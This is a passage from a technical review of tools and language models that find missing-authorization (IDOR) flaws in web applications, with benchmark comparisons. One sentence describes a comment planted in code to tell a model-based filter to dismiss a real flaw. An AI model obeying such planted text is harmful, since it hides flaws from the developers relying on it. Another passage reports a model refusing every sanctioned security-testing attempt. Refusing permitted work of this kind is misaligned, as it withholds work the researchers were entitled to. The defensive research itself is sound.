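3. **Follow the identifiers.** `invoice_lines` has no account column. But suppose that some page loads the caller's own invoices and uses their numbers to fetch the lines. MOCGuard follows the numbers from one query to the other and infers that the lines have owners too.
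4. **Check the queries.** MOCGuard collects every query on these tables that a request can influence, and reports those without an owner condition.

| Query | Where the values come from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = :id` | `id` from the request | Reported |
| `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = :id AND account_id = :acc` | `id` from the request, `acc` from the session | Accepted |
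| `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = :id AND account_id = :acc` | Both from the request | Reported |
| `SELECT * FROM invoice_lines WHERE invoice_id = :id` | `id` from the request | Reported |

The second and third queries are identical, but the third is unsafe because the client chooses the account, the same mistake as in `link_only`. MOCGuard accepts an owner condition only if the client can't control the value.

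The condition may also be in the code around the query. MOCGuard would accept the first query if an `if` statement compared the invoice's `account_id` with the caller's and ended the request when they differed. Checking both places reduces false alarms. MOCGuard raised 19 on the 37 applications, compared with 91 when Liu and colleagues made it ignore conditions in queries and 72 when they made it ignore conditions in the code.

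One of the flaws it found was in mall, an online shop program with more than 70,000 stars on GitHub. An endpoint marked an order as paid when it received the order's number, without checking whose order it was.

### Organizations, parents and statuses

The billing service's actual policy, in which invoices belong to organizations, needs more than an owner column. Huang and colleagues studied 101 published flaws and found four kinds of rule, all of which they could derive from relations between tables:

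| Rule | Example from the billing service | Flaws where the check was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A user may change only their own profile | 63 |
| Membership | Only members may change an organization's settings | 7 |
| Hierarchy | Members may cancel invoices that belong to their organization | 9 |
| Status | Nobody may add a line to an invoice that is already closed | 22 |

Their tool, BolaRay, infers these rules for PHP applications. In the billing service, a `memberships` table would pair users with organizations, and each invoice would include its organization. From this, BolaRay would infer that cancelling an invoice requires the two checks in `both_checks`.

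But BolaRay ignores statements that only read data, because Huang and colleagues could not reliably distinguish confidential data from public data. The four original endpoints return an invoice without changing it, so BolaRay would report none of them.

### Using the lists that an application gives its users

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2025) say in *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero Trust Principle* that fixed rules of this kind don't suit every application. Their tool, BolaZ, starts from how an honest user obtains an identifier. Usually one endpoint returns a list of objects, and the page then sends one object's identifier to another endpoint. For example, a "My invoices" page might show a Cancel button in each row.

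BolaZ traces the identifier through the server and browser code to connect the two endpoints. It then takes the query behind the list, removes conditions that only shorten the results, such as a search word or a page limit, and treats what remains as the rule. Callers may therefore cancel only the invoices that the list could show them. This resembles the site maps of 2011, since both methods take what the interface offers as evidence of what the developers intended. BolaZ applies the idea to individual objects, so it can distinguish two customers with the same role.

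The rule BolaZ infers is only as strict as the list the application sends to the user. A blog might send every post to every reader and have the browser hide the Delete button on other people's posts. In one of the test projects, BolaZ couldn't interpret the condition that hid the button, so it failed to connect the delete endpoint to the list. Connecting them without that condition would not have helped. BolaZ applies no restriction when a list covers the whole table, so it would miss an endpoint protected only by a hidden button.

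### How well the tools performed

| Tool | Language or framework | Applications | Real flaws | False alarms | Checks reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site maps, by Sun and colleagues | PHP | 7 | 8 | 2 | Whole pages only |
| RoleCast, by Son and colleagues | PHP and JSP | 11 | 13 | 3 | No |
| SPACE, by Near and Jackson | Ruby on Rails | 50 | 23 | 10 | Yes |
| BolaRay, by Huang and colleagues | PHP | 25 | 193 | 54 | No |
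| MOCGuard, by Liu and colleagues | Java | 37 | 161 | 19 | Yes |
| BolaZ, by Wu and colleagues | Java with Spring Boot | 10 | 35 | 1 | Yes |

More than two-thirds of each tool's reports were correct, which is far better than the ready-made rules of CodeQL and Semgrep did on this class of flaw. The tools are also fast. SPACE took at most 64 seconds per application, and MOCGuard averaged 76 seconds. But each team chose its own applications, so these results can't be used to rank the tools. BolaZ's result is especially narrow, because 24 of the 35 flaws it found came from two projects. Its reports also depended on sending forbidden identifiers to a running application and examining the responses.

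The number of missed flaws is much less certain. Liu and colleagues report 100% recall for MOCGuard, but they measured it only against flaws that MOCGuard or the rebuilt MACE had found. Huang and colleagues also report 100% recall for BolaRay, on 15 known flaws. They started with 31 known flaws in PHP applications but excluded 16 because they involved reading data. If those 16 count as misses, recall falls to 48%. The researchers had also used the remaining 15 flaws, among others, to derive BolaRay's rules.

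Wu and colleagues adapted BolaRay to Spring Boot and ran it on their own ten projects. It found 27 of the 35 flaws and raised three false alarms. All eight flaws it missed involved reading data.

### Public data and shared objects

MOCGuard's 82 reports about queries that write data were all correct, but 19 of its 98 reports about queries that read data were false alarms. These false alarms happened because many objects have an owner but are open for everyone to see. In an online shop, for example, only the seller should be able to change a product's price, but every customer needs to read it. The database schema is the same whether the price is public or secret.

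SPACE relies on a person to mark the public types of object in the mapping. BolaRay avoids this decision by ignoring reads, so it misses leaks of private data. MOCGuard's approach is probably the best of the three for the billing service, because a few false alarms about public prices do less harm than an overlooked endpoint that returns anybody's invoice.

Shared objects cause false alarms on writes as well. BolaRay correctly inferred that users own their photos in Admidio, a program for managing clubs and other groups. But Admidio lets anyone with a photo-editing permission edit any photo, so BolaRay's reports of missing owner checks were wrong. On an auction site, the seller owns the listing, but any bidder may change the column that holds the current bid. Wu and colleagues found the same problem with a Like button, which updates someone else's comment. BolaZ avoids that false alarm because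 the application gives every reader the comment's identifier along with the button.

In these cases the tool has identified the owner correctly, but other people are also allowed to act. Developers can record these exceptions for the tool, but someone has to know about them first.

### Dependence on one language or framework

Yang and colleagues point out that each static analyzer for these flaws models one language or framework and the way it accesses data. Adapting a method to another framework can take considerable work. Huang and colleagues described 100 library functions by hand, at an average of 13 lines each, to run BolaRay on applications that reach the database through those functions. MOCGuard needs the file that creates the database tables, and it supports only relational databases.

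Some methods also depend on habits that developers later abandon. RoleCast recognizes roles from how an application divides its pages into files. Liu and colleagues say that this no longer works for current Java applications, which build their pages from templates. None of the tools in the table supports Go, Python or TypeScript, so a team using those languages would first have to port one.

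## What does a language model find when it reviews alone?

Static analyzers can often work out who owns an object, but they can't tell whether it is meant to be public. A language model has learned from code and text how applications usually treat invoices, profiles and price lists. A table named `invoices` with an `org_id` column suggests private records, and an endpoint named `public_profile` suggests the opposite. This avoids the manual marking of types that SPACE required. But the model is guessing the policy from what similar applications do, and the guess would be wrong for a city council that publishes every invoice it pays.

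### Reading the policy from names and neighbouring code

Names can show a gap between what developers intended and what they wrote. In one application that Semgrep examined, the web framework called a function named `validate_project_access` before it served a project's documents. The function did nothing, and a comment inside it deferred the implementation to the next version. The model reported the gap, but a rule that recognizes guards by name would have accepted the function.

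A model can also find evidence of a flaw by comparing neighbouring endpoints. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes a flaw that a model found in Outline, a program for writing documents in teams. Adding a person to a document required permission to manage its users, but adding a whole group required only permission to edit. Someone who could edit a document could therefore add a group they belonged to, give it administrator rights, and gain those rights themselves. Both endpoints had a permission check, so a search for missing checks would have missed the flaw. To find it, the model had to treat adding a group and adding a person as the same kind of action.

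In another case the model judged an inconsistency harmless. Users with read-only access to a document could duplicate it into a folder where they had write access. The model noted that they could have copied and pasted the text anyway.

GitHub's researchers had GPT-5 models review 40 code repositories in stages. A model first described each component, its endpoints and what ordinary users may do there, and then suggested likely kinds of flaw. In a fresh session, a model checked each suggestion against the code. It had to cite files and lines, and the researchers told it in the prompt that finding nothing was acceptable. The model upheld 38 of 241 suggested access-control issues, more than in any other category. The researchers then checked 91 distinct reports of all kinds and rejected 20 as false and 52 as too minor, which left 19 worth reporting. They don't give these results by category,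 so we don't know how many of the 38 were real flaws. At least some were serious. In WooCommerce, a widely used program for online shops, any logged-in customer could see the names, addresses and phone numbers on guests' orders.

### Semgrep's 2025 tests of two coding agents

An agent is a language model that can open files, search them and run commands on its own. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) tested two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini. Newer models have long replaced both, so the study's success rates are out of date, but its account of the errors is still useful.

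Semgrep chose 11 open-source Python web applications, most with tens of thousands of lines of code. It ran each agent once per application for each of six kinds of flaw, using the same short prompt. The prompt was written as if by a core developer who had heard that the code contained several such flaws and wanted all of them found, explained and fixed. Semgrep's researchers judged all 445 reports by hand and tried out most of them, especially the IDOR reports. A follow-up also tested a newer OpenAI model on IDOR.

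| Agent and model | Real flaws, all six kinds | Real flaws among IDOR reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 46 (14% of reports) | 13 of 59 (22%) |
| Codex with o4-mini | 21 (18% of reports) | 0 of 5 |
| Codex with GPT-5-Codex | Not reported | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Claude Code's precision was higher on IDOR than on any other kind of flaw. Only 2 of its 38 reports of SQL injection, a flaw that suits taint analysis, were right. The study has no figures for recall.

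The 22% depends heavily on one application, where all ten of Claude Code's IDOR reports were correct. In the other ten applications, only 3 of 49 were. The prompt may also have encouraged false reports, since it told the agents that flaws existed.

### Guards outside the code being read

In the follow-up, Semgrep sorted the IDOR reports by where the application's guard was. The table shows how many reports in each group were correct.

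| Where the guard was | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Codex with GPT-5-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No check at all | 11 of 16 | 0 of 5 |
| Within one function or file | 3 of 6 | 1 of 25 |
| Spread across several files | 0 of 19 | 1 of 10 |
| In middleware or the framework | 0 of 18 | 0 of 4 |

(The Claude Code column adds up to 14 real flaws, one more than Semgrep's total, and Semgrep doesn't explain the difference.) The last two rows contain 37 of Claude Code's 59 reports, and all 37 were wrong. In the invoice service, a guard spread across files could look like this:

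```python
# billing/views.py
def show_invoice(request, invoice_id):
    caller = require_login(request)
    return fetch_invoice(caller, invoice_id).as_json()

# billing/service.py
def fetch_invoice(caller, invoice_id):
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
    if not invoice.readable_by(caller):
        raise Forbidden()
    return invoice

# billing/models.py
class Invoice(Model):
    def readable_by(self, user):
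        return user.belongs_to(self.org_id)
```

This endpoint is safe, but someone reading only `views.py` will see a login check, an invoice number from the client and a returned invoice, much as in `login_only`. Semgrep found that the models usually reasoned within a single function or, at best, a single file. One of the typical false alarms it described had this structure, with the ownership check in a method of the database class.

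Guards in middleware are harder to find because the endpoint contains no call that leads to them. In Django, a separate routes file can wrap an endpoint in a permission check. In Flask-RESTful, another Python library, an endpoint can inherit its checks from a parent class. To find these guards, a reviewer has to apply the framework's conventions and look in the right file.

A report of a missing guard can be wrong if the guard is in code that the model did not read. This error can't occur when the application has no check anywhere, which is probably why Claude Code did best in the first row. The five wrong reports in that row may have concerned data that was meant to be open, because Semgrep says that when there is no check, the only question is whether the omission was deliberate. Semgrep often saw the models flag public profiles and shared resources, and warns that an automatic fix would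 break those features.

Semgrep reports that asking the model to look for the application's authorization mechanisms sometimes corrects these errors, but this usually takes several prompts, and the model can still make false assumptions. The newer models that GitHub used also missed some checks when an application had several layers of them.

A model that reads only part of the code can also miss real flaws, because each function looks reasonable on its own. Semgrep (2026) describes code that passes the caller's username from function to function for the audit log but never uses it to restrict the database query. Other endpoints make the same mistake as `member_only`. They check the caller's access to a parent object and then delete a child object by its number alone.

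### Different findings on each run

Semgrep also repeated the IDOR prompt three times on three of the applications, and the findings differed every time. In one application, the runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. That application had supplied 10 of Claude Code's 13 real IDORs in the main test. If the main test had produced only 3 reports there, Claude Code would have had at most 6 real IDORs out of 52 reports.

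Semgrep's explanation is that a large application contains more text than a model can use reliably at one time. The agent therefore replaces some of what it has read with a summary, which can leave out function names, file paths and steps of reasoning. In one application, a proposed repair didn't reuse a class that already handled authorization. The explanation is plausible, but Semgrep didn't test it. It could have, for example, given the agent the same code in smaller parts.

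The variation causes a problem for teams that track findings automatically, because many tracking systems assume that developers have fixed a flaw once a scan stops reporting it. With a model, the flaw may still be there, and the next scan may report it as new. Running the prompt several times and merging the results gives a fuller list, and Semgrep noticed that the runs eventually repeated the same findings. But each run costs money and adds false alarms.

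### Does the model find the flaw or remember it?

Security researchers often test tools on teaching applications, which contain deliberate flaws for students to find. Semgrep avoided these because models have probably read both the code and the published solutions. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) used 26 of them, and the best general-purpose model it tested found about half of the 676 known flaws, with a precision of 79%. Pellew and Raza acknowledge the problem but argue that the benchmark's 120 pieces of safe but suspicious code reduce the risk that memory distorts the results. That code can expose false alarms, but it can't show whether the model worked out a real flaw or remembered it.

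Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, measured the effect directly. Their benchmark, AnonVul, contains 132 published business-logic flaws from open-source software in nine programming languages. A business-logic flaw breaks a rule specific to the application, and missing authorization is one kind. The researchers prepared each flaw in four steps:

1. **Build a running copy.** They installed the vulnerable version in an isolated environment with invented users and data.
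2. **Remove the identity.** They replaced product names, version numbers and revealing web addresses, but kept the roles, permissions and workflows. Graylog, a program for managing log files, became "operations-console".
3. **Add a hidden detector.** It records a success only if the forbidden effect occurs. In Graylog, a user with read-only rights could create an access token in an administrator's name. The detector looks for a token that one user has created for another without permission.
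4. **Check the detector.** They replayed a known attack and confirmed that it succeeded on the vulnerable version and failed on the repaired one.

Each agent received a test account and attacked the running copy twice, first without the source code and then with it. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5.

| Model | Found without source code | Found with source code | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
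| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70% | 26.52% | 23.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91% | 21.21% | 18.56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.36% | 25.00% | 18.18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.64% | 21.21% | 17.42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55% | 6.82% | 5.68% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52% | 7.58% | 4.55% |

Source code helped every model, but all six together found only 63 of the 132 flaws. They did about 12 percentage points better on access control than on the rest of the benchmark, so the overall rates somewhat understate their success on missing authorization.

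The researchers then restored the names and version numbers for 20 of the flaws, without revealing the flaws themselves. The success rate rose from 21.25% (51 of 240 attempts) to 40.83% (98 of 240). The largest increase was for Copyparty, a file-sharing program, from 2 of 12 attempts with the name hidden to all 12 with it visible. In one of those runs, the model recalled a Copyparty search function by name before it found the flaw.

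Recognition could also mislead a model. Of the 240 attempts, 64 went from failure to success when the names were restored, but 17 went from success to failure. On Gitea, a program for hosting code, Kimi K2.6 recalled several old vulnerabilities and spent its time looking for those instead of the one in the test. Each attempt ran only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

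The gain doesn't mean that the models had memorized the answers. They explicitly mentioned past vulnerabilities or flaws typical of the product in only 24.2% of the attempts with visible names. A model that knows a product can also legitimately use its knowledge of how the interface works and what the roles are for. But it would have no such knowledge of a company's private billing service. A test on famous open-source software is therefore likely to overstate how well a model will do on private code, even if the flaw itself is too recent for the model to have read about it. The size of the overstatement is uncertain because 20 selected flaws are too few to give a correction that applies to other software.

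### Why the models failed, and why an attack differs from a review

Yang, Xu and colleagues classified all 1,353 failed attempts in the main test. The most common cause, at 35%, was failure to work out the rule that the application should have enforced. This caused 59% of the failures by Claude Opus 4.8, the most successful model. Working out such rules is the main thing a model was supposed to add. For example, one flaw in Gitea let a collaborator with read-only access use a single request to download a release that the project had not yet published. GPT-5.4 reported four genuine defects in Gitea, but it never recognized that the release was unpublished and that this user should not have it.

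Other failures would matter less in a code review. In n8n, a program for automating office tasks, Kimi K2.6 found in the source code that a function for stopping a running task didn't check whose task it was. The attempt counted as a failure because the model never tried to stop another user's task. In a code review, reporting the function would have been enough. However, an attacker gets responses from the application, which can correct a false assumption about a guard. The detectors also counted only the one flaw chosen for each task, so the four defects GPT-5.4 found didn't count. For these reasons, 23.11% isn't an estimate of the share of missing checks Claude Opus 4.8 would find by reading code.

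The main test also used models that were no longer the best available when the paper appeared in October 2026. The researchers tried two stronger ones, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on ten flaws that all six models had failed to find, with limits of 60 minutes and $50 per attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 on policy grounds, and the researchers list these attempts as blocked and the model as unranked. The refusals don't show how well it can find such flaws. They also don't show that it would refuse to review a team's own code, since the task was to attack a running application.

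### Newer models given only a prompt

In 2026 Semgrep ran a series of tests that are closer to code review. Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026) describes giving the model basic tools for moving through the code and a prompt that explains what an IDOR is, what to ignore and how to search. The test covers four open-source codebases in which people have already reviewed possible flaws. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports 275 reviewed cases by late August, of which 144 were real flaws. A Semgrep article on the model GLM-5.3 (2026) gives results from earlier in August.

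| Model | Recall, 22 July | Recall, 14 August | Recall, 25 August | Precision, 25 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Not tested | 58.8% | 38.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.0% | 34.5% | 34.5% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.0% | Not listed | 29.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | Not listed | 24.7% | 75.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 23.8% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 68.0% |

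Most of the flaws these models report are real, whereas in 2025 more than three-quarters of Claude Code's IDOR reports were false. The more detailed prompt may explain part of this improvement, and the applications were also different. The models' main weakness is now that they miss flaws. Claude Security and Codex Security, the packaged products from Anthropic and OpenAI, also missed most of them.

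The recall figures are too unstable to rank the models. GLM 5.2 had higher recall than GPT-5.6 Luna in July but less than half of Luna's recall in August. Semgrep published two very different figures for Claude Opus 5 within eleven days and doesn't explain the change, though it acknowledges that IDOR results vary between runs and that the rule for matching reports to known flaws affects the score. Even by the higher figure, Claude Opus 5 missed about two in five flaws. The series doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or other models released since August, which may do better.

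Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) tested whether the models' correct reports depend on the actual flaw. When Semgrep added the missing guard, the reports disappeared for every model. When it replaced variable and function names with meaningless ones, 78% to 100% of the reports remained, depending on the model. The models' correct reports were therefore responses to the missing check. The reports that disappeared after renaming aren't necessarily a sign of memorization, because names are also evidence of what the developers intended.

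This audit used only the hardest of the four codebases, which contained 27 real IDORs. All five models found four of them, some but not all models found another four, and no model found the other 19. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each reported almost the same findings in all five runs, so they showed little of the variation seen in 2025, but each found only about 15% of the flaws.

About half of the 19 missed flaws involved checks spread along the path of a request, but the others were much simpler. The models found every IDOR in the file download code but missed the same mistake in endpoints for documents, prompts and tools. Semgrep concludes that the models had learned the textbook example and not the general principle. The models may instead have stopped searching before they examined those endpoints, and the published results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

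## How can program analysis and a model divide the work?

Because analyzers lack information about the policy and models miss endpoints, many systems combine the two. These systems differ mainly in which one makes the final decision about whether the code has a flaw.

| Arrangement | The model's part | The program's part | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Names the sources and sinks | Searches for paths between them | The program |
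| Filtering | Keeps or dismisses each alert | Raises the alerts | The model, but only about those alerts |
| Selection | Judges whether the code is safe | Picks the code to judge | The model |
| Verification | Lists the accesses and the guards that protect them | Tests each claimed guard against the code | The program |

### The model labels functions for an analyzer

Taint analysis can follow input only through functions that somebody has described to it. CodeQL has descriptions for more than 360 Java library modules, but real projects use many others. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, had a model fill the gaps:

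1. CodeQL lists the library functions that a Java project calls and the parameters of its own public functions.
2. The model labels the sources and sinks for one kind of flaw, such as path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder.
3. CodeQL searches for paths from a source to a sink.
4. The model reads each path with some of the surrounding code and dismisses those it considers false alarms.

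The last step is filtering, so IRIS combines two of the arrangements. On 120 published flaws, IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 and CodeQL alone found 27. IRIS needed the model's labels for both sources and sinks to reach 55. It found 36 with the model's sources and CodeQL's sinks, and 24 with CodeQL's sources and the model's sinks.

All 120 flaws were path traversal or some form of injection. The IRIS documentation now lists eleven supported classes, and none is CWE-862, CWE-863 or CWE-639. The closest is CWE-807, which covers security decisions that rely on untrusted input, such as the role cookie in MITRE's medical records program. CWE-807 doesn't fit an endpoint such as `login_only`, which makes no such decision.

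Suppose that somebody adds missing authorization as a twelfth class and rewrites the billing service in Java. The model labels `invoice_id` as a source and `load_invoice` as a sink. The result then depends on the type of the identifier:

- **Invoice numbers are integers.** IRIS reports none of the four versions of the endpoint. The documentation's template for new classes treats every numeric value as sanitized, which suits injection but not authorization.
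- **Invoice identifiers are text.** CodeQL reports all four versions, including the safe one, and the model has to sort them out in the last step.

Better labels would not solve this. Li, Dutta and Naik define a specification as a triple ⟨*T*, *F*, *R*⟩, where *T* is a kind of program point, such as an argument or a return value, *F* identifies the function, and *R* is its role (source, sink, propagator or sanitizer). The label for the invoice lookup would be ⟨argument, `load_invoice`, sink⟩. Ownership relates two values in the same request, the caller and the invoice, but the triple describes only one of them.

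Sanitizer labels can't distinguish the safe version from the flawed ones either. IRIS doesn't infer these labels because sanitizers seldom vary for the flaws it targets, but guards vary widely between applications.

Some newer systems, such as *QLCoder* (2025), have the model write whole queries. Like a rule that a team writes for itself, a query could require a specific comparison between the caller and the invoice's organization, but the model would need to know the policy first. It is also unclear how much of the work to give the model. *Less Is More* (2026) notes that neither IRIS nor QLCoder included a controlled comparison of different levels of model involvement.

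### The model filters an analyzer's alerts

Filtering reduces the analyzer's false alarms. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe a filter called BugLens in *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*. An analyzer had produced 251 reports on Linux device drivers, and only 24 were real bugs. BugLens kept all 24 and only 9 of the false reports, which raised precision from 10% to 72%. Human reviewers had dismissed four of the 24 real bugs.

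BugLens first asks the model to ignore every check and assume that an attacker can set the suspicious value to anything. If no harm could follow, BugLens dismisses the report. Otherwise, the model works out under what conditions the program reaches the dangerous operation, collects the checks along the way, and determines on which paths each check limits the value. For example, one function limits a number only when a configuration setting is on.

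In a test on 120 reports with 22 real bugs, OpenAI's o3-mini dismissed 18 of the real bugs when given a simple prompt and none when given the full procedure. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that models given a simple prompt tend to call code safe because it contains a check, without working out whether the check is effective. In the billing service, a model that did this would call `link_only` and `member_only` safe. The procedure didn't suit every model. With it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised 2 false alarms instead of 51 but dismissed 13 real bugs instead of 1.

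Agrawal and Ahi (2025), in *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius*, passed Semgrep's alerts on 25 projects to a small model they had trained for the task. False alarms fell from 225 to 20. They also report 100% recall, but their reference list contains 170 flaws, the same number SAST-Genius found. Semgrep alone had found 125 of them. A filter could not have added the other 45, so the system must either do more than filter or count some alerts differently.

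One of their examples shows how a correct dismissal can leave an authorization flaw undiscovered. Semgrep reported a possible SQL injection where a `user_id` from the request entered a database query. The model correctly dismissed the injection alert because the code converted the value to an integer. But the prompt covers only the type of flaw in the alert, so it didn't direct the model to check whether the caller may read that user's record.

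### Why a filter can't recover a missing alert

The ready-made rules of CodeQL or Semgrep raise no alert about the missing guard in `login_only`, so the model has nothing to review and the final report lists no problems.

This limits recall. Let *F* be the set of real flaws and *A* the set the analyzer reports. A filter can only remove items from *A*, so its recall is at most |*A* ∩ *F*| / |*F*|. In the test by Duarte and colleagues, CodeQL and Semgrep reported none of the 30 authorization flaws, so even a perfect filter would have found none. Their own tool found 19 of the 30, so the source code contained enough evidence to find most of them. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Semgrep flagged 17.1% of the vulnerable endpoints, so a filter on those alerts could not have exceeded 17.1% recall.

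A broader rule lets the combined system find more flaws. If the analyzer reports every lookup that uses an identifier from the client, all four versions of the invoice endpoint reach the model, which should dismiss only `both_checks`. But if the model wrongly dismisses `member_only`, no later step restores the alert. Yang and colleagues criticize existing hybrids for treating such dismissals as final, because a check that looks right can mislead a model about authorization. Agrawal and Ahi warn that an attacker could also hide a comment in the code that instructs the model to call a serious flaw a false alarm.

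*vEcho* (2026) makes a related criticism of IRIS, whose model receives only the paths that CodeQL reports and stops once it has judged them. GitHub's researchers ran into this limit too. They first used models to sort static analysis alerts, then let models suggest possible flaws themselves to avoid restricting the search to specific types. By March 2026, GitHub had reported more than 80 flaws found with the second approach, many of which let one user log in as another or read another's private data.

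### The analyzer selects code and the model judges it

In selection, the analyzer doesn't have to recognize a flaw. It only has to find code that deserves a closer look. Semgrep sells a product of this kind, Semgrep Multimodal, which it launched in Semgrep's *Attackers Can't Have All the Advantage* (2026). Moxon (2025), in *Catching IDORs, Broken Authorization, and Other Logic Issues with Semgrep AI-Powered Detection*, describes the steps in an earlier test version. On the billing service they would work like this:

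1. Semgrep lists the endpoints, including all four versions of the invoice endpoint.
2. The agent looks for login, permission and role checks in each one.
3. Taint analysis follows `invoice_id` from the request to the database query.
4. The model reads the functions along that path and judges whether a check protects the invoice.

The taint path is the same in the safe and the flawed versions. That made it useless as a verdict, but here it only tells the model which few functions to read out of perhaps thousands. Semgrep suggests four questions for the final step. For `member_only` and Ben's successful request, the answers are:

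| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does the caller control? | `org_id` and `invoice_id` |
| Which objects do these values identify? | Organization 40 and invoice 7301 |
| Which object does the check cover? | Organization 40 |
| Which object does the endpoint return? | Invoice 7301 |

The last two answers differ, and nothing in the code connects them, so the endpoint has a flaw. Asking the same questions also finds endpoints that check an object's status instead of its owner, such as those Semgrep describes that start a business process after checking only that it is ready to start.

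Several errors are still possible. If the analyzer doesn't recognize an endpoint, the model never reviews it. A guard in middleware may lie outside the taint path, which can cause a false alarm. The model still has to guess the policy, and if it accepts an inadequate check, nothing tests its answer. The second step is also risky, because a pipeline that dropped every endpoint with a login check would drop all four versions. Semgrep's later findings include many endpoints that require a login, so its product evidently doesn't drop all such endpoints.

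Early evidence for the product came from customers. Moxon reports that 80% of trial participants found real IDORs worth investigating, and that at one customer 61% of the reports were correct. Moxon compares the 61% with the 22% that Claude Code achieved in Semgrep's 2025 study, but that study used different applications, so some of the gap may come from differences in the code.

### Testing a running service instead of reading its code

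Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a tool called BOLABuster that reads only the description of a web service's interface. A model picks out endpoints whose parameters identify an object, such as `invoiceId`, and works out which other endpoints supply those identifiers. It then writes test scripts that involve at least two users. In Unit 42's example, Alice creates an article and a comment, and Bob receives both identifiers and tries to delete the comment. A model reads the results, and people confirm any flaw it reports.

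BOLABuster found 15 vulnerable endpoints in Easy!Appointments, a scheduling program. In Grafana, a program for displaying data, it found that users outside an organization could delete that organization's dashboard snapshots if they had the snapshots' keys. Unit 42 doesn't report how many flaws the method missed or how often the model was wrong.

This method avoids some code review mistakes, because a guard in middleware takes effect whether or not the model detects it. But the result depends on which request the script sends. Suppose Alice belongs to organization 12, Ben belongs to another organization, and the script logs in as Ben and requests `/orgs/12/invoices/7301`, using both of Alice's identifiers. `login_only` and `link_only` return the invoice, so the test exposes their flaws. `member_only` returns an error and appears safe. To expose its flaw, the script must combine Alice's invoice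 number with Ben's organization number.

### Taking the rule from similar functions

*Argus* (Faheem, 2025) addresses the problem of guessing what protection each function should have. Phone makers modify Android and sometimes add functions without adequate protection. Argus uses static analysis to summarize the paths through each function, and a model identifies the sensitive operations on those paths. The tool then searches for similar operations whose protection level is known and gives them to the model as examples. Without such context, Faheem notes, models tend to recommend too much protection, which would cause false alarms about functions that are meant to be open. On five modified versions of Android, Argus found flaws such as unrestricted access to the Wi-Fi hotspot settings on one phone.

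On the billing service, the examples would be other endpoints that return invoices. If most of them resembled `both_checks`, they would help the model identify the check missing from `login_only`. If they were all copies of `login_only`, they would mislead the model, just as they would mislead RoleCast.

In both selection and filtering, an access passes as safe if the model accepts its guard. Verification takes that decision away from the model. In FLINT, a tool by Yang and colleagues, the model can propose that a guard protects an access, but only a verifier, a program that follows fixed rules, can accept the proposal.

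### Semgrep's August 2026 comparison

In August 2026, Semgrep compared its hybrid with two products from model developers on the same versions of four repositories. People had reviewed 275 possible IDORs in those repositories and found that 144 were real.

| Product | Recall | Precision | Real flaws found | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Multimodal | 59.9% | 57.5% | About 86 | About 64 |
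| Claude Security with the model Mythos | 13.9% | 80.1% | About 20 | About 5 |
| Codex Security | 11.3% | Not given | About 16 | Unknown |

(The last two columns follow from the percentages and the 144 real flaws.)

Multimodal found 63 flaws that Claude Security missed. It found 40 of these in all three of its runs, so its findings are fairly repeatable, but a team that ran it only once could miss some of the other 23.

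Multimodal finds more flaws than Claude Security, but more than two in five of its reports are wrong. If checking a report takes 20 minutes, Claude Security's 25 reports would take about 8 hours and yield 20 flaws, while Multimodal's 150 would take 50 hours and yield 86. The 66 additional flaws would therefore take 42 more hours to find, or about 38 minutes each. That is worthwhile if the invoices are confidential and somebody has the time.

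The short list is better for automatically blocking code changes, since developers may start to ignore a tool that often blocks sound code. But an endpoint's absence from the list is very weak evidence that it is safe. Claude Security missed about 124 of the 144 flaws, so a team that fixed everything on its list would still have most of them.

### How did Semgrep choose the 275 cases?

Semgrep tested its own product on its own labels. Its article doesn't name the four repositories or explain how the 275 cases were chosen, and the choice could change the result considerably. If reviewers started from reports by Multimodal or an earlier version of it, the cases would leave out many flaws that Multimodal can't find. Multimodal's measured recall would then be too high, and the other products would get no credit for finding those flaws. MOCGuard's 100% recall has the same problem. A list from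 an independent manual review of every endpoint would be much fairer. Semgrep also doesn't say how many flaws Claude Security found that Multimodal missed.

Even with fair labels, the comparison would not show that program analysis caused the difference, because the products may also differ in model, instructions and computing time. In Semgrep's own tests that month, Claude Opus 5 with only basic tools and a detailed prompt nearly matched Multimodal's recall in one set of results. In a later set, Claude's recall was much lower, but its precision was well above Multimodal's. A careful prompt may therefore account for much of the hybrid's lead over the packaged products.

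The best test would run one model with and without the analyzer on the same code. In March, Semgrep said Multimodal finds up to eight times as many real flaws as the models alone, with half the false alarms. The eightfold figure is a best case and isn't specific to authorization.

### Figures from other testers

The figures above for Claude Security and Codex Security come from a competitor. Results from elsewhere don't fill the gap, because they either combine authorization with other flaws or leave it out:

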